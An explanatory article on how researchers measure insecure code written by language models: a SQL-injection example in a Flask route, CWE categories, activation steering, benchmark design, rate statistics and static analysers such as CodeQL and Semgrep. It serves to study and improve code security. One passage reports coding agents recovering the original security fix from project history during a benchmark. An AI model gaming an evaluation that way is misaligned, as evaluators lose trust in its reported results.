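# Measuring the security of code written by language models: insecure-code rates and internal representations

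## Insecure code from language models and the two ways to measure it

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. That text includes source code, so the models can also write software. In June 2021, GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types, and acknowledged that Copilot might reproduce insecure patterns from the public code it was trained on. Later that year, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave Copilot 89 programming tasks and found security flaws in about 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced. They had chosen tasks in which a naive solution could be insecure, so this rate does not apply to all the code Copilot writes.

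That figure comes from collecting programs, labeling each one secure or insecure, and calculating the share that are insecure, without looking inside the model. Newer studies examine the numbers inside the model while it writes, to find out whether any of them correspond to the flaw. Both approaches draw on basic ideas from software security, and the second also requires a rough picture of how a language model works. One short program can illustrate most of these ideas.

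### A web route with a flaw, and the same route without it

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, print a small Python program that records orders for shares. It uses Flask, a Python library for building websites, and SQLite, a lightweight database that keeps its data in a file. When a logged-in user submits the order form, Flask runs a function (a "route"), which begins, in slightly shortened form, like this:

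```python
@app.route('/buy_order', methods=['POST'])
def buy_stock():
    username = session['username']
    name = request.form['stock_name']
    quantity = request.form['stock_quantity']
    db = sqlite3.connect("orders.db")
    cursor = db.cursor()
```

The function now has to write the order into a table called `orders`. It does so with a command in SQL, the language that programs use to address databases. One way is to build the command by joining strings:

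```python
    cursor.execute("INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('" + username
                   + "','" + name + "','" + quantity + "')")
```

The other way puts question marks, called placeholders, where the values belong, and passes the values separately:

```python
    cursor.execute("INSERT INTO orders VALUES (?,?,?)",
                   (username, name, quantity))
```

(The pair in the paper does not quite match, because the placeholder version there stores a fourth value, the word "buy". An INSERT like this one needs exactly one value per column, as SQLite's *INSERT* documentation explains, so the two could not both run on the same table. The pair above has three values on each side.)

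If Alice orders 10 shares of ACME, the string-joined version produces the command `INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('alice','ACME','10')`. The placeholder version sends the database a command with three gaps and three values to fill them. Both versions add the same row to the table, so both pass an ordinary functional test, which checks that the code works by submitting an order like Alice's and looking for the row.

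The trouble starts when a value contains a single quote, because SQL uses that character to mark where a piece of text ends. Say that a user called Mallory types this into the quantity field:

```
10'),('alice','ACME','5000
```

String joining then yields:

```sql
INSERT INTO orders VALUES ('mallory','ACME','10'),('alice','ACME','5000')
```

A single INSERT can add several rows, so the database now holds an order for 5,000 shares in Alice's name that Alice never placed. With placeholders, the database only stores Mallory's whole string, including the quotes, as the quantity of Mallory's own order.

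This is SQL injection. A better-known form appends a whole second command, and MITRE's *CWE-89* entry gives an example that deletes everything in a table. That form would fail here because Python's `execute()` raises an error if it receives more than one statement. The forged order works because it stays inside one statement. Python's *sqlite3* documentation explicitly warns against assembling queries from strings and recommends placeholders instead.

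A functional test could still expose the problem by chance. If the tester picked a company called O'Reilly, the apostrophe would break the string-joined command and the test would fail. But a test suite of typical orders need not include such a name, so passing it is no evidence that the route is safe.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and static analysers

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of the types of mistake that lead to security problems. SQL injection is CWE-89. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to do damage. The string-joined INSERT is a weakness even in a file that nobody ever runs, and it becomes a vulnerability once a broker puts the route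 online and Mallory can reach the form.

Vulnerabilities have their own catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE* page. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a specific vulnerability in the Log4j logging library, and CWE-917 is the type of mistake behind it. A flaw in code that a language model has just written can have a CWE number, but it normally can't have a CVE record until somebody deploys the code.

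Studies of generated code therefore mostly count weaknesses, though the papers often call them vulnerabilities. Pearce and colleagues call a program "vulnerable" if it definitely shows the characteristics of a CWE. They don't judge whether it can be exploited, because that would require assumptions about the attacker and the program's environment.

The CWE list is also a hierarchy. In MITRE's research view, the top level consists of pillars, the most abstract kinds of mistake. Classes come next and are still independent of any language or technology. Base weaknesses, below classes, are specific enough to suggest how to detect and prevent them, and variants, at the bottom, belong to a certain type of product. For example, CWE-20 (improper input validation) is a class under the pillar CWE-707 (improper neutralization). One of the base weaknesses under CWE-20 is CWE-1284, which covers programs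 that accept a quantity without checking it properly.

Pearce and colleagues illustrate this branch with a few lines of C that prompt the user for the number of items on a shopping list and then allocate that much memory without checking the number. The code falls under CWE-20 and, more precisely, under CWE-1284. It may also fall under the variant CWE-789, because a very large number causes a very large memory allocation, and under a different class, CWE-400, because the user can exhaust the machine's resources. The same oversight can therefore have up to four labels, so any count by type of weakness depends on the level of classification used.

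CWE-89 is a base weakness on a different branch. Its parent in the research view is CWE-943, a class for query languages in general. *CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration)*, a glossary from the security-training company PentesterLab, gives a simplified hierarchy from CWE-707 through CWE-74 (injection) to CWE-89. SQL injection and missing input checks thus have little in common beyond their pillar. Wendlinger and colleagues nevertheless describe the flawed order route as improper input validation, which is the name of CWE-20. That description is loose, and MITRE's *CWE-20* entry discourages using the number for real vulnerabilities because narrower entries exist.

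When a paper reports that a program is secure, this can only mean that the researchers didn't find the weaknesses they checked for. The placeholder version of the route, for example, is free of CWE-89 but still weak under CWE-1284, because it doesn't check that the quantity is a sensible number and will record an order for minus five shares.

Checking thousands of programs for security flaws by hand takes too long, so researchers mostly rely on static analysers, which search source code for known flaw patterns without running it. CodeQL and Semgrep are two common ones. On the order route, such a tool can report that text from a web form ends up inside an SQL command. Pearce and colleagues show CodeQL reporting this flaw in a login page that Copilot wrote. Some weaknesses depend on context outside the file, and Pearce and colleagues had to inspect the programs for some of their tasks by hand.

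### How a transformer writes the line

Almost all current code-writing models are transformers, a type of neural network. Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or stretches of blank space. Codex, the OpenAI model family behind the original Copilot, had separate tokens for runs of each length from 2 to 25 spaces, because source code has so much indentation.

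The model then produces one token at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, often with some randomness, and appends it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. Because of the randomness, the same prompt can lead to an INSERT statement built by joining strings on one attempt and one that uses a placeholder on the next.

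In the order route, the string-joined and placeholder versions diverge right after `INSERT INTO orders VALUES (`. A quote mark there almost certainly begins the string-joined version, while a question mark begins the placeholder version. Wendlinger and colleagues point out that security flaws are often this localised, since a single wrong function name or off-by-one error can compromise a whole program. Pearce and colleagues stress that a model of this kind generates a likely continuation of the preceding code, which need not be a good one. A file full of string-joined queries therefore makes another more probable.

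What happens inside the model at that moment? The first step turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In Llama3.1-8B, a model from Meta that Wendlinger and colleagues use for most of their analysis, the vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through 32 layers, one after another. Each layer has two parts:

- Attention heads move information between tokens. At the opening bracket after `VALUES`, a head might bring in information from the earlier lines where the program read the web form. In a model that writes text from left to right, heads can draw only on the current token and those before it.
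- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector of each token on its own.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. The vector that accumulates all these additions is the residual stream, and there is one for every token. Wendlinger and colleagues write a layer as two lines, where $a_{l-1}$ is the residual stream that enters layer $l$ and the sum runs over the attention heads $h$ of that layer:

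$$a'_{l-1} = a_{l-1} + \sum_h h(a_{l-1})$$

$$a_l = a'_{l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}(a'_{l-1})$$

(The formulas omit some details, such as the rescaling of vectors between steps.) After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Anything that affects whether the model favors the quote mark or the question mark must reach the residual stream at that position before this conversion.

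The model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Its weights, or parameters, are fixed after training, but its activations depend on the text, so the two versions of the order route produce different ones. Counting only the residual stream at the end of each layer, Llama3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 activations per token, or about 26 million for a function of 200 tokens, which is too many for anyone to interpret by eye.

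### What each kind of measurement asks, and what it needs

Output-level measurement estimates how often a model's output is insecure. For the order route, a researcher might have a model complete the function 100 times and run a static analyser over the results. If the analyser flags 37 completions for joining strings (the number is invented), the measured insecure-code rate on that task is 37%. Because the method needs only the programs, Pearce and colleagues could study Copilot even though GitHub had not disclosed how it scanned a user's file or what it sent to the model. The method works on any model that returns text, so researchers can also use it to compare commercial models with freely available ones.

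Researchers use internal measurement to find what in the model accompanies or produces the insecure choice. They can show that something accompanies the choice by finding a pattern in the activations that differs between secure and insecure code, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Showing that it produces the choice requires changing it and checking whether the code changes too. Wendlinger and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream during generation. In the order route, the model joined strings when they added the vector in one direction, and it used placeholders when they reversed the direction.

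They also conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw while writing it, but they measured only how closely the activations at each token line up with a direction computed from pairs of secure and insecure programs. A close match could reflect a representation of the flaw itself, or something else that tends to occur with it in those examples.

To record or alter a model's activations, researchers must run the model on their own machines, so they need an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded. A company can do the same with its own closed model, but outsiders cannot repeat the work. Wendlinger and colleagues used six open models with between 7 and 16 billion parameters. They did not test larger models but expect their results to carry over, citing earlier findings of similar concepts across models of different sizes.

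## Choosing coding tasks and computing an insecure-code rate

To measure how often a model writes insecure code, a researcher needs a set of coding tasks, the model's attempts at each task, a label marking each program as secure or insecure, and a rule for turning the labels into a percentage. Researchers make these choices differently, and published rates for recent models range from about a quarter to about a half. The labels also contain errors, but even with perfect labels, the same model can have quite different rates depending on the other choices.

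### Completions, instructions, applications and repositories

Pearce and colleagues set the pattern with their study of Copilot. They took MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, left out seven that their set-up could not test, and wrote three short unfinished programs in C or Python for each of the other 18. Each program stopped at a point where naive code would contain the weakness. One was a web handler for buying stock, similar to the order route. They requested 25 completions per program, discarded duplicates and anything that did not compile even after small automatic repairs, and checked the rest with CodeQL or by hand. These 54 tasks yielded 1,084 programs, of which 477 (44%) were insecure. The study's overall figure of about 40% also includes 17 versions of a single SQL task (152 insecure programs out of 407) and 18 tasks in Verilog, a hardware description language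 (56 out of 198).

Completion tasks take few resources to run, and labelling is simple because each task targets one weakness, but the resulting labels are narrow. Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness its task targeted, so a login page free of SQL injection counted as secure even if it stored passwords badly. They also did not test functional correctness, so if a task called for deleting a database record and Copilot wrote code to update it instead, the program could still count as secure.

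A second group of benchmarks describes each task in plain language, as many people now do when they ask for code. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, gave models 1,404 such instructions, covering eight programming languages and 50 CWEs. The instructions came from a corrected version of CyberSecEval, an earlier benchmark from Meta. Some of the original prompts had effectively required insecure code, for example by insisting on an outdated hash function, and others had names or comments that gave away the weakness. Datta and colleagues report that correcting these two problems raised the measured share of secure code by 10.4 and 17.7 percentage points, with no change to the models.

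*SeCodePLT* (2024) covers 44 types of weakness in Python, C, C++ and Java, with more than 5,900 samples in its 2025 revision. It starts with written or collected seed tasks, each with a vulnerable and a repaired solution, and uses a language model and simple renaming rules to produce variants. Most samples come with tests for both functionality and security, so a program can be classified as incorrect, correct but insecure, or correct and secure.

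*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing whole web backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 specifications with each of 14 frameworks. The evaluators start each finished application, run functional tests and then attack it with scripted exploits. A successful exploit demonstrates a real vulnerability, but a program that withstands these exploits may still be vulnerable to others, so the share of programs that withstand them is an upper bound on the share that are secure.

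*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) uses GPT-5 instead of human experts to write the tests and exploits. On BaxBench's specifications, the generated tests did as well as the expert ones or better, which tightened the bound on the insecure-code rate. *AutoBaxBuilder* also adds 40 new specifications at three difficulty levels, partly because published benchmarks eventually end up in training data. Anyone quoting a BaxBench result should therefore say which specifications and exploits it used.

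Repository tasks most resemble professional work. For *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed 105 functions from 30 real Java projects and had models rewrite them from their documentation. In some of these tasks, unsafe data passes through dozens of function calls before it does any harm, which no short completion task can reproduce. But the tasks are so hard that the best model passed the functional tests only 16% of the time, which leaves few working programs to compare for security.

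A real project may also contain the answer to the task. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe* reports that some coding agents, which are programs that let a model read files and run commands, recovered the original security fix from the project's version history. The company had to add a check for this.

### Why risky tasks do not give an everyday rate

Let $r_t$ be the share of insecure programs on tasks of type $t$, and $w_t$ the share of real requests that are of that type. The everyday rate is then

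$$R = \sum_t w_t\, r_t$$

A benchmark estimates some of the $r_t$ but uses its own weights instead of $w_t$. Pearce and colleagues put all the weight on risky tasks. As an invented example, suppose that risky tasks make up 10% of programmers' requests, and that a model writes insecure code on 40% of them and on 2% of all other tasks. Its everyday rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%. If risky tasks made up half of all requests, the rate would be 21%.

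The insecure-code rate on a benchmark may also be too low. Real programs are longer than benchmark completions, so they have more places where a weakness can occur, and a study that checks for one weakness per task misses any others.

Field data would help, but they are scarce. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fu and others that found security weaknesses in nearly 30% of Python snippets and 25% of JavaScript snippets written by AI in open-source projects. The study's sample is selected, since it contains only code that developers chose to keep, publish and identify as AI-written.

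An insecure-code rate measured on risky tasks is a reasonable way to compare two models, or two versions of one model, on the same tasks. It shouldn't be reported as the share of all AI-generated code that is insecure.

### Prompt wording, temperature and number of samples

Small changes to a prompt can change the insecure-code rate. Pearce and colleagues tested this with 17 versions of one SQL task. The unmodified prompt led to 6 insecure programs out of 25. Adding the words "in a secure manner" led to 10 out of 25, and misspelling words throughout the file led to 13 out of 23. With so few programs, the difference between 6 and 10 could easily be chance. Changes to the surrounding code had a much clearer effect. None of 18 completions was insecure when the file already contained a safe SQL function, compared with 17 of 18 when it contained an unsafe one.

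Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, varied wording on a larger scale. They used a grammar parser to turn 150 plain-language requests into 12,960 variants, each missing exactly one phrase or clause, and ran the variants through three open-weight models. Insecure code became more likely when the missing piece expressed a condition or a qualification, or came from the opening clause. This is partly a matter of wording and partly a change of task, since removing the condition that only logged-in users may see a page, for example, changes what the code must do.

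Evaluators also choose whether to mention security in the prompt. Vero and colleagues use three prompts in BaxBench: one that doesn't mention security, one with a general reminder, and one that names the weaknesses likely to occur in the task. They call the last unrealistic because a developer would have to foresee every pitfall. In *SeCodePLT*, a reminder improved results for all tested models. But Wang and colleagues found that general security guidelines in the prompt often led to code that did not compile. A reminder can therefore reduce the number of insecure programs partly by reducing the number of working programs, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

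Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. Suppose that in the order route the model gives 60% to the quote mark that begins the string-joined version and 40% to the question mark that begins the placeholder version, ignoring all other tokens. At a temperature of 0.4, the quote mark's share rises to 73%. At 0, the model always picks the more likely token, so every sample is insecure. If the two probabilities were reversed, the model would appear completely secure on this task at temperature 0, even though it would join strings in 40% of samples at temperature 1.

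Sampling settings vary a lot between studies. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. Pearce and colleagues kept Copilot's default, which GitHub did not disclose. Von Arx and colleagues drew three samples per task from ordinary models at a temperature of 0.4. To save money, they drew only one per task from each reasoning model (a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), at temperature 0 where possible. Their comparison of the two groups therefore reflects differences in settings as well as models.

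### Several rates from the same ten programs

Suppose a model attempts one task ten times, with these results:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Passes the functional tests, secure | 3 |
| Passes the functional tests, insecure | 3 |
| Fails the functional tests, flagged as insecure | 1 |
| Fails the functional tests, not flagged | 2 |
| Does not compile | 1 |

Four of the ten programs are insecure, which is 40% of all samples and 44% of the nine that an analyser can process. Of the six programs that work, three are insecure, or 50%. Pearce and colleagues, who discarded invalid programs, would report 44%. Datta and colleagues count any output that is not complete code as insecure, so that a model cannot score well by writing an essay instead of code. If the program that doesn't compile is also incomplete, their rule gives five out of ten. A headline figure for programs that are "incorrect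 or insecure" would be 70%.

Computing the rate over only functional programs excludes code that nobody would deploy, but it compares models on different programs. A weak model that solves only the easiest tasks may look secure because those tasks offer few chances for a mistake. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) therefore reports results with several denominators. Two of its runs on BaxBench's 28 specifications show that changing the denominator can reverse a ranking. In one run, with the Python framework FastAPI and no mention of security, 26 applications worked and 17 of those resisted every exploit, which is 65% of the working applications and 61% of all 28. In the other, with an agent that received security requirements and used a different framework, 19 worked and 16 of those resisted every exploit, which is 84% of the working applications but only 57% of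 all 28. The two runs differ in too many ways to show whether the requirements helped.

Many papers use a family of measures that allow for several attempts. The original, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples passes the functional tests. If a researcher has drawn $n$ samples for a task and $c$ of them pass, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

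averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the chance of drawing $k$ samples that all fail. Secure-pass@k has the same formula, but $c$ now counts only programs that are both functional and secure. In the example $c$ is 3, so secure-pass@1 is 30%. For $k=5$, there are 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten and 21 ways to choose five that include none of the three good ones, so secure-pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%.

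Secure@k-pass, despite the similar name, first discards everything that fails the functional tests. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ functional programs is secure. With $p$ functional programs, of which $s$ are secure, it is

$$\text{secure@}k\text{-pass} = 1 - \binom{p-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{p}{k}$$

With $p=6$ and $s=3$, this gives 50% for one program and 80% for two.

Large values of $k$ are misleading for security. A programmer with five attempts can run the unit tests and keep a program that passes, so pass@5 corresponds to something people do. But the programmer can't tell from the unit tests which of the passing programs are secure. Someone who picks at random among the functional programs in the example gets an insecure one half the time, even though secure-pass@5 is above 90%. Values at $k=1$ are closer to what a user receives.

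### Published rates since 2021

According to Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, Majdinasab and others' 2023 replication of the Copilot study found weaknesses in about 27% of the generated code. Datta and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 8 to 34 billion parameters and labelled the outputs with the Insecure Code Detector, CyberSecEval's static analyser. It flagged an average of 29% of outputs as insecure, with rates for individual models ranging from 27% to 32%.

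Most of the figures for newer commercial models come from companies that sell security products and so have an interest in alarming results. Veracode has a model complete functions that can be written securely or insecurely, then checks the code with its own static analyser. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports a known flaw in 45% of cases across all models. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), which covers 11 newer models and 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 did best at 68% secure, and six models fell between 50% and 53%. *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (Watson, 2025) had reported 72% for the smaller and older GPT-5 Mini on Veracode's 80-task benchmark. The gap between 68% and 72% is about three tasks, so it does not show that OpenAI's models became worse.

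| Study | Model | Tasks | Labelling | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot, 2021 | 89 completions | CodeQL or manual review | 40% of distinct valid programs |
| Datta and colleagues | Five open-weight models | 1,404 instructions | Insecure Code Detector | 27–32% of all outputs |
| Veracode | GPT-5.5 | 80 completions | Veracode's analyser | 32% of tasks |
| Vero and colleagues | Models available in early 2025 | 392 web backends | Exploits | About half of functional programs |
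| *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* | Direct model call, 2026 | 28 web backends | Exploits | 35% of functional programs |

The kind of task, the labelling and the denominator change along with the model, and any of them could account for differences of this size, so these rows can't be read as a trend.

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, by Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, has models develop a program over several rounds of instructions. GPT-5 produced correct and secure code in 39.7% of cases and correct but insecure code in 12.2%. Correct but insecure programs therefore make up 12% of all its programs and 24% of its correct ones. For Claude Opus 4, the figures are 13% and 25%.

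Scores on repository tasks can be far lower. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, each of the five models produced code that was both functional and secure on fewer than 6% of first attempts. Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard for coding agents based on SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In March 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on function and 17.3% on security. If the security score counts only solutions that also work, as is common in this field, then 37.4% of the solutions failed the functional tests and about 72% of the working ones were insecure. In that case the scores don't support Endor Labs' conclusion that more than 80% of AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities in realistic settings, because solutions can miss the security score just by failing the functional tests. *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a summary of published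 results by the software company Uvik, lists the best score for "secure correctness" as 29.0%, for Claude Fable 5 in the code editor Cursor.

The 2025 revision of SeCodePLT reports results for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini. Those two did best, but more than half of their C and C++ programs failed the functional tests. These results no longer describe the best available models, though the tasks are still usable.

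Recent models still often write insecure code on tasks where a security weakness is easy to introduce, and none of these studies found a model that reliably avoids it. It is less clear whether the rate has fallen since 2021. Veracode's average has hardly changed across its tests, while the replication of the Copilot study found a clear drop.

### Why 1,000 programs can be worth 122

Suppose a study has 100 tasks with ten samples each, and 400 of the 1,000 programs are insecure. The textbook formula for the 95% interval around 40% gives

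$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{1000}} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 percentage points either way. The formula assumes 1,000 independent observations, and these are not independent. The model does generate each sample separately, but all ten samples of a task share whatever makes that task easy or hard. If the first completion of the order route joins strings, the second probably will too. The ten samples reveal a lot about that route and very little about the other tasks that the researcher could have chosen.

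Statisticians describe this with the within-task correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if knowing one sample's label says nothing about the next, and 1 if all samples of a task always agree. With $m$ samples per task, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For $m = 10$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.8, this factor is 8.2, so the 1,000 programs carry as much information as 1,000 / 8.2 ≈ 122 independent ones. The interval widens to about 9 points either way. A correlation this high occurs when a model nearly always writes secure code for some tasks and insecure code for others.

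Pearce and colleagues' results show the same pattern in a milder form. In one task all 24 programs lacked a check for a null pointer, while in another none of 18 had the targeted weakness. The counts they print for their 54 main tasks give a within-task correlation of about 0.31. With that correlation, the interval around their 44% is about 8 points either way, compared with 3 from the textbook formula. The correlation may be higher in ordinary sampling, because they removed duplicate completions, which are always either all secure or all insecure.

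Drawing more samples per task adds little precision. In the example, going from 10 to 50 samples per task raises the effective sample size only from 122 to 124, and it can never exceed 125. With 1,000 different tasks and one sample each, the interval would shrink to 3 points. Several samples per task are still useful for estimating the rate on each task or calculating secure-pass@k.

Tasks can also be related to each other. BaxBench's 392 tasks are 28 specifications, each in 14 frameworks, and *SeCodePLT* has up to ten variants of each seed. The safe approach is to treat each specification or seed as one unit. A researcher can do this with a cluster bootstrap, which means recalculating the rate on many random selections of whole units, drawn with replacement, to see how much it varies. To compare two models, it is better to take the difference on each task and then average the differences,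 because much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out.

### Rates by weakness and severity scores

An overall rate hides large differences between weaknesses, so a breakdown by weakness can help a developer see where to look. In the tests by Datta and colleagues, 45% to 53% of outputs were insecure on tasks for CWE-338 (using a predictable random-number generator where security requires an unpredictable one), compared with 2% to 16% on tasks for CWE-94 (code injection).

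*SeCodePLT* reports that a language-model judge classified only 4 of 30 prompts for CWE-338 (use of a cryptographically weak random-number generator) in the original CyberSecEval as describing a situation in which security mattered. A predictable generator is harmless in a dice game, for example. If many of the other 26 prompts remained after the later corrections, part of the high insecure-code rate for CWE-338 comes from code that poses no danger.

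The samples are also small. Datta and colleagues used 1,404 prompts for 50 CWEs, an average of 28 per weakness, which gives a rate of 30% a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. For SQL injection, their percentages correspond to 61 prompts. CodeLlama wrote insecure code for 23 of them and DeepSeek-Coder for 16, a difference that could be due to chance. A table with 50 weaknesses and five models will also contain some extreme values by chance. Pearce and colleagues had only three tasks per weakness. Their 60% for path traversal, in which a user tricks a program into opening files outside the permitted folder, combines tasks with 17 insecure programs out of 18, 5 out of 23 and 7 out of 7, so a different choice of three tasks could have given a very different rate.

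The mix of weaknesses also affects the overall rate. Log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records, accounts for 56% of the tasks in RealSec-bench, while path traversal and command injection have one task each. An average over these tasks therefore mostly reflects how well models avoid log injection.

A plain rate also gives a forged log entry the same weight as a flaw that lets an attacker take over the server. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues address this with a severity-weighted score. They use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of published vulnerabilities. CodeQL's developers group past CVEs by their type of weakness and take the 75th percentile of the CVSS scores in each group, a value that three quarters of those vulnerabilities do not exceed:

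$$S(\text{CWE}_i) = P_{75}\big(\text{CVSS}(\text{CVE}_1, \dots, \text{CVE}_k)\big)$$

The score for a model is the sum of these values over all weaknesses that CodeQL reports in its ten samples of a task. To judge a countermeasure, such as a different prompt, they calculate how much it reduces the sum:

$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}} \times 100\%$$

For example, suppose ten programs have three findings of severity 9 and five of severity 4, for a total severity of 47. After a change of prompt, there is one finding of severity 9 and six of severity 4, for a total of 33. The number of findings has fallen by 12.5%, but total severity has fallen by about 30% because there are two fewer findings of severity 9.

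The score depends on some debatable assumptions. It treats two findings of severity 4 as equal to one of severity 8, which CVSS was not designed to support. One oversight that falls under several CWE numbers can count several times. The weights reflect past vulnerabilities in deployed software, so the same weakness receives the same value in a hobby script as in a bank's login page. The score is also a sum that grows with the number of samples, so only runs of equal size can be compared.

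In one study, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) reduced weaknesses more than any change to the prompt did. However, the training examples were secure completions of the same ten scenarios used for testing, so the improvement may not carry over to new tasks.

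## Labelling code with static analysers and checking the labels

Most published insecure-code rates rely on labels from static analysers, which often disagree. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three analysers on the same Python programs. CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%.

### How CodeQL traces the flaw in the order route

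CodeQL works in three steps, which GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes: it turns the source code into a database, runs queries against the database, and converts the results into a readable form. For the order route, two commands are enough:

```
codeql database create orders-db --language=python
codeql database analyze orders-db --format=sarif-latest --output=results.sarif
```

The first command reads the Python files and stores them as tables in a database. The database also holds the syntax tree (how statements and expressions nest), the control flow graph (the order in which statements can run) and the data flow graph (where each value can go). The second command runs a set of queries and writes the findings to a file.

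A query for SQL injection has to know where untrusted data enters a program and where such data could do harm. These places are called sources and sinks. In simplified form, the core of the query looks like this:

```ql
module OrderConfig implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n) { n instanceof RemoteFlowSource }
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n) { n = any(SqlExecution e).getSql() }
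}
module OrderFlow = TaintTracking::Global<OrderConfig>;
```

Each predicate is a function that returns true or false. `RemoteFlowSource` stands for any input from a remote user, which includes the fields of a Flask form, and `SqlExecution` stands for any call that runs an SQL command. CodeQL then looks for a path from a source to a sink. In the string-joined version of the route, it finds this one:

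1. `request.form['stock_quantity']` is a source.
2. An assignment copies the value into `quantity`.
3. The `+` operator puts it inside a longer string.
4. That string becomes the first argument of `cursor.execute`, which is a sink.

Plain data flow analysis follows only unchanged values, so it would stop at the third step. The query uses taint tracking, which also follows a value through operations that change it but keep some of the user's text. The stock name reaches the sink in the same way, by a separate path. In the placeholder version, the first argument is a fixed string. The user's values go into the second argument, which is not a sink, so CodeQL reports nothing.

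A query can also define sanitisers, which are steps that make the data harmless. For example, if the route accepted a stock name only when it matched an entry in a fixed list, the path for the name would end at that check.

This analysis depends on descriptions of the libraries a program uses. CodeQL does not read the source code of a program's dependencies, as the software consultancy Tweag (2025) explains, so its developers had to specify what Flask's `request.form` returns. Tweag gives the example of `sarge.run`, a function from a small Python library that executes system commands. Until somebody adds it to CodeQL's list of sinks, a program can pass user input straight to it without triggering an alert. This matters for generated code because a model may use a library that the analyser's developers never described.

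The output file uses SARIF, a standard format for static analysis results. Each finding contains the query's ID, a location in the code and, for queries of this type, the steps of the path. An evaluation script can look up the CWE number in the tags of the query's metadata. For example, GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* lists the ID `py/sql-injection` with the tag `external/cwe/cwe-089`. One flawed program can produce several findings. GitHub's *CodeQL glossary* defines a path result as a pair of source and sink, and the single INSERT statement in the order route has two such pairs. Counting flagged programs instead of findings avoids this double counting.

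### Pattern rules

Semgrep's simplest rules describe what suspicious code looks like. This one would catch the order route:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: sql-joined-in-execute
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Joins strings to build an SQL command
    pattern: $CURSOR.execute($A + $B)
```

The names with dollar signs match any expression. The rule needs no database or list of sources, and it runs quickly. But it would miss the same flaw if the program stored the joined string in a variable and passed that variable to `execute` on the next line. It would also flag a harmless command that joins two fixed strings. CodeQL handles both cases correctly. (Semgrep also has a mode that tracks data flow, so the difference is more between kinds of rule than between the two products.) Bandit, an analyser for Python, likewise checks the syntax tree for risky constructs.

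The two approaches differ most on code fragments, which models often write. In a GitHub bug report, *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user asked why CodeQL had not flagged a function that builds an SQL string, and attached a Bandit scan for comparison. The reply was that the function only creates and returns a string, which is safe until other code runs it as a query. Similarly, if a model wrote the order code as a helper function that takes `name` and `quantity` as arguments, with no web form in the file, CodeQL would have no remote source to start from, but the Semgrep rule above would still flag it. The right label depends on what code calls the function, which the file doesn't show.

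Dai and colleagues give a real example of this. A model wrote a function that runs a backup script with `subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])`, and CodeQL found no flaw. They count the result as a missed command injection because the function doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run whatever script the caller provides, so another reviewer could reasonably have called the function secure.

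### Weaknesses that analysers miss, and files they cannot read

Some weaknesses consist of something that isn't there. Suppose that a model adds a second route, which cancels a user's orders:

```python
@app.route('/cancel_orders', methods=['POST'])
def cancel_orders():
    db = sqlite3.connect("orders.db")
    db.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE username = ?",
               (request.form['username'],))
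    db.commit()
```

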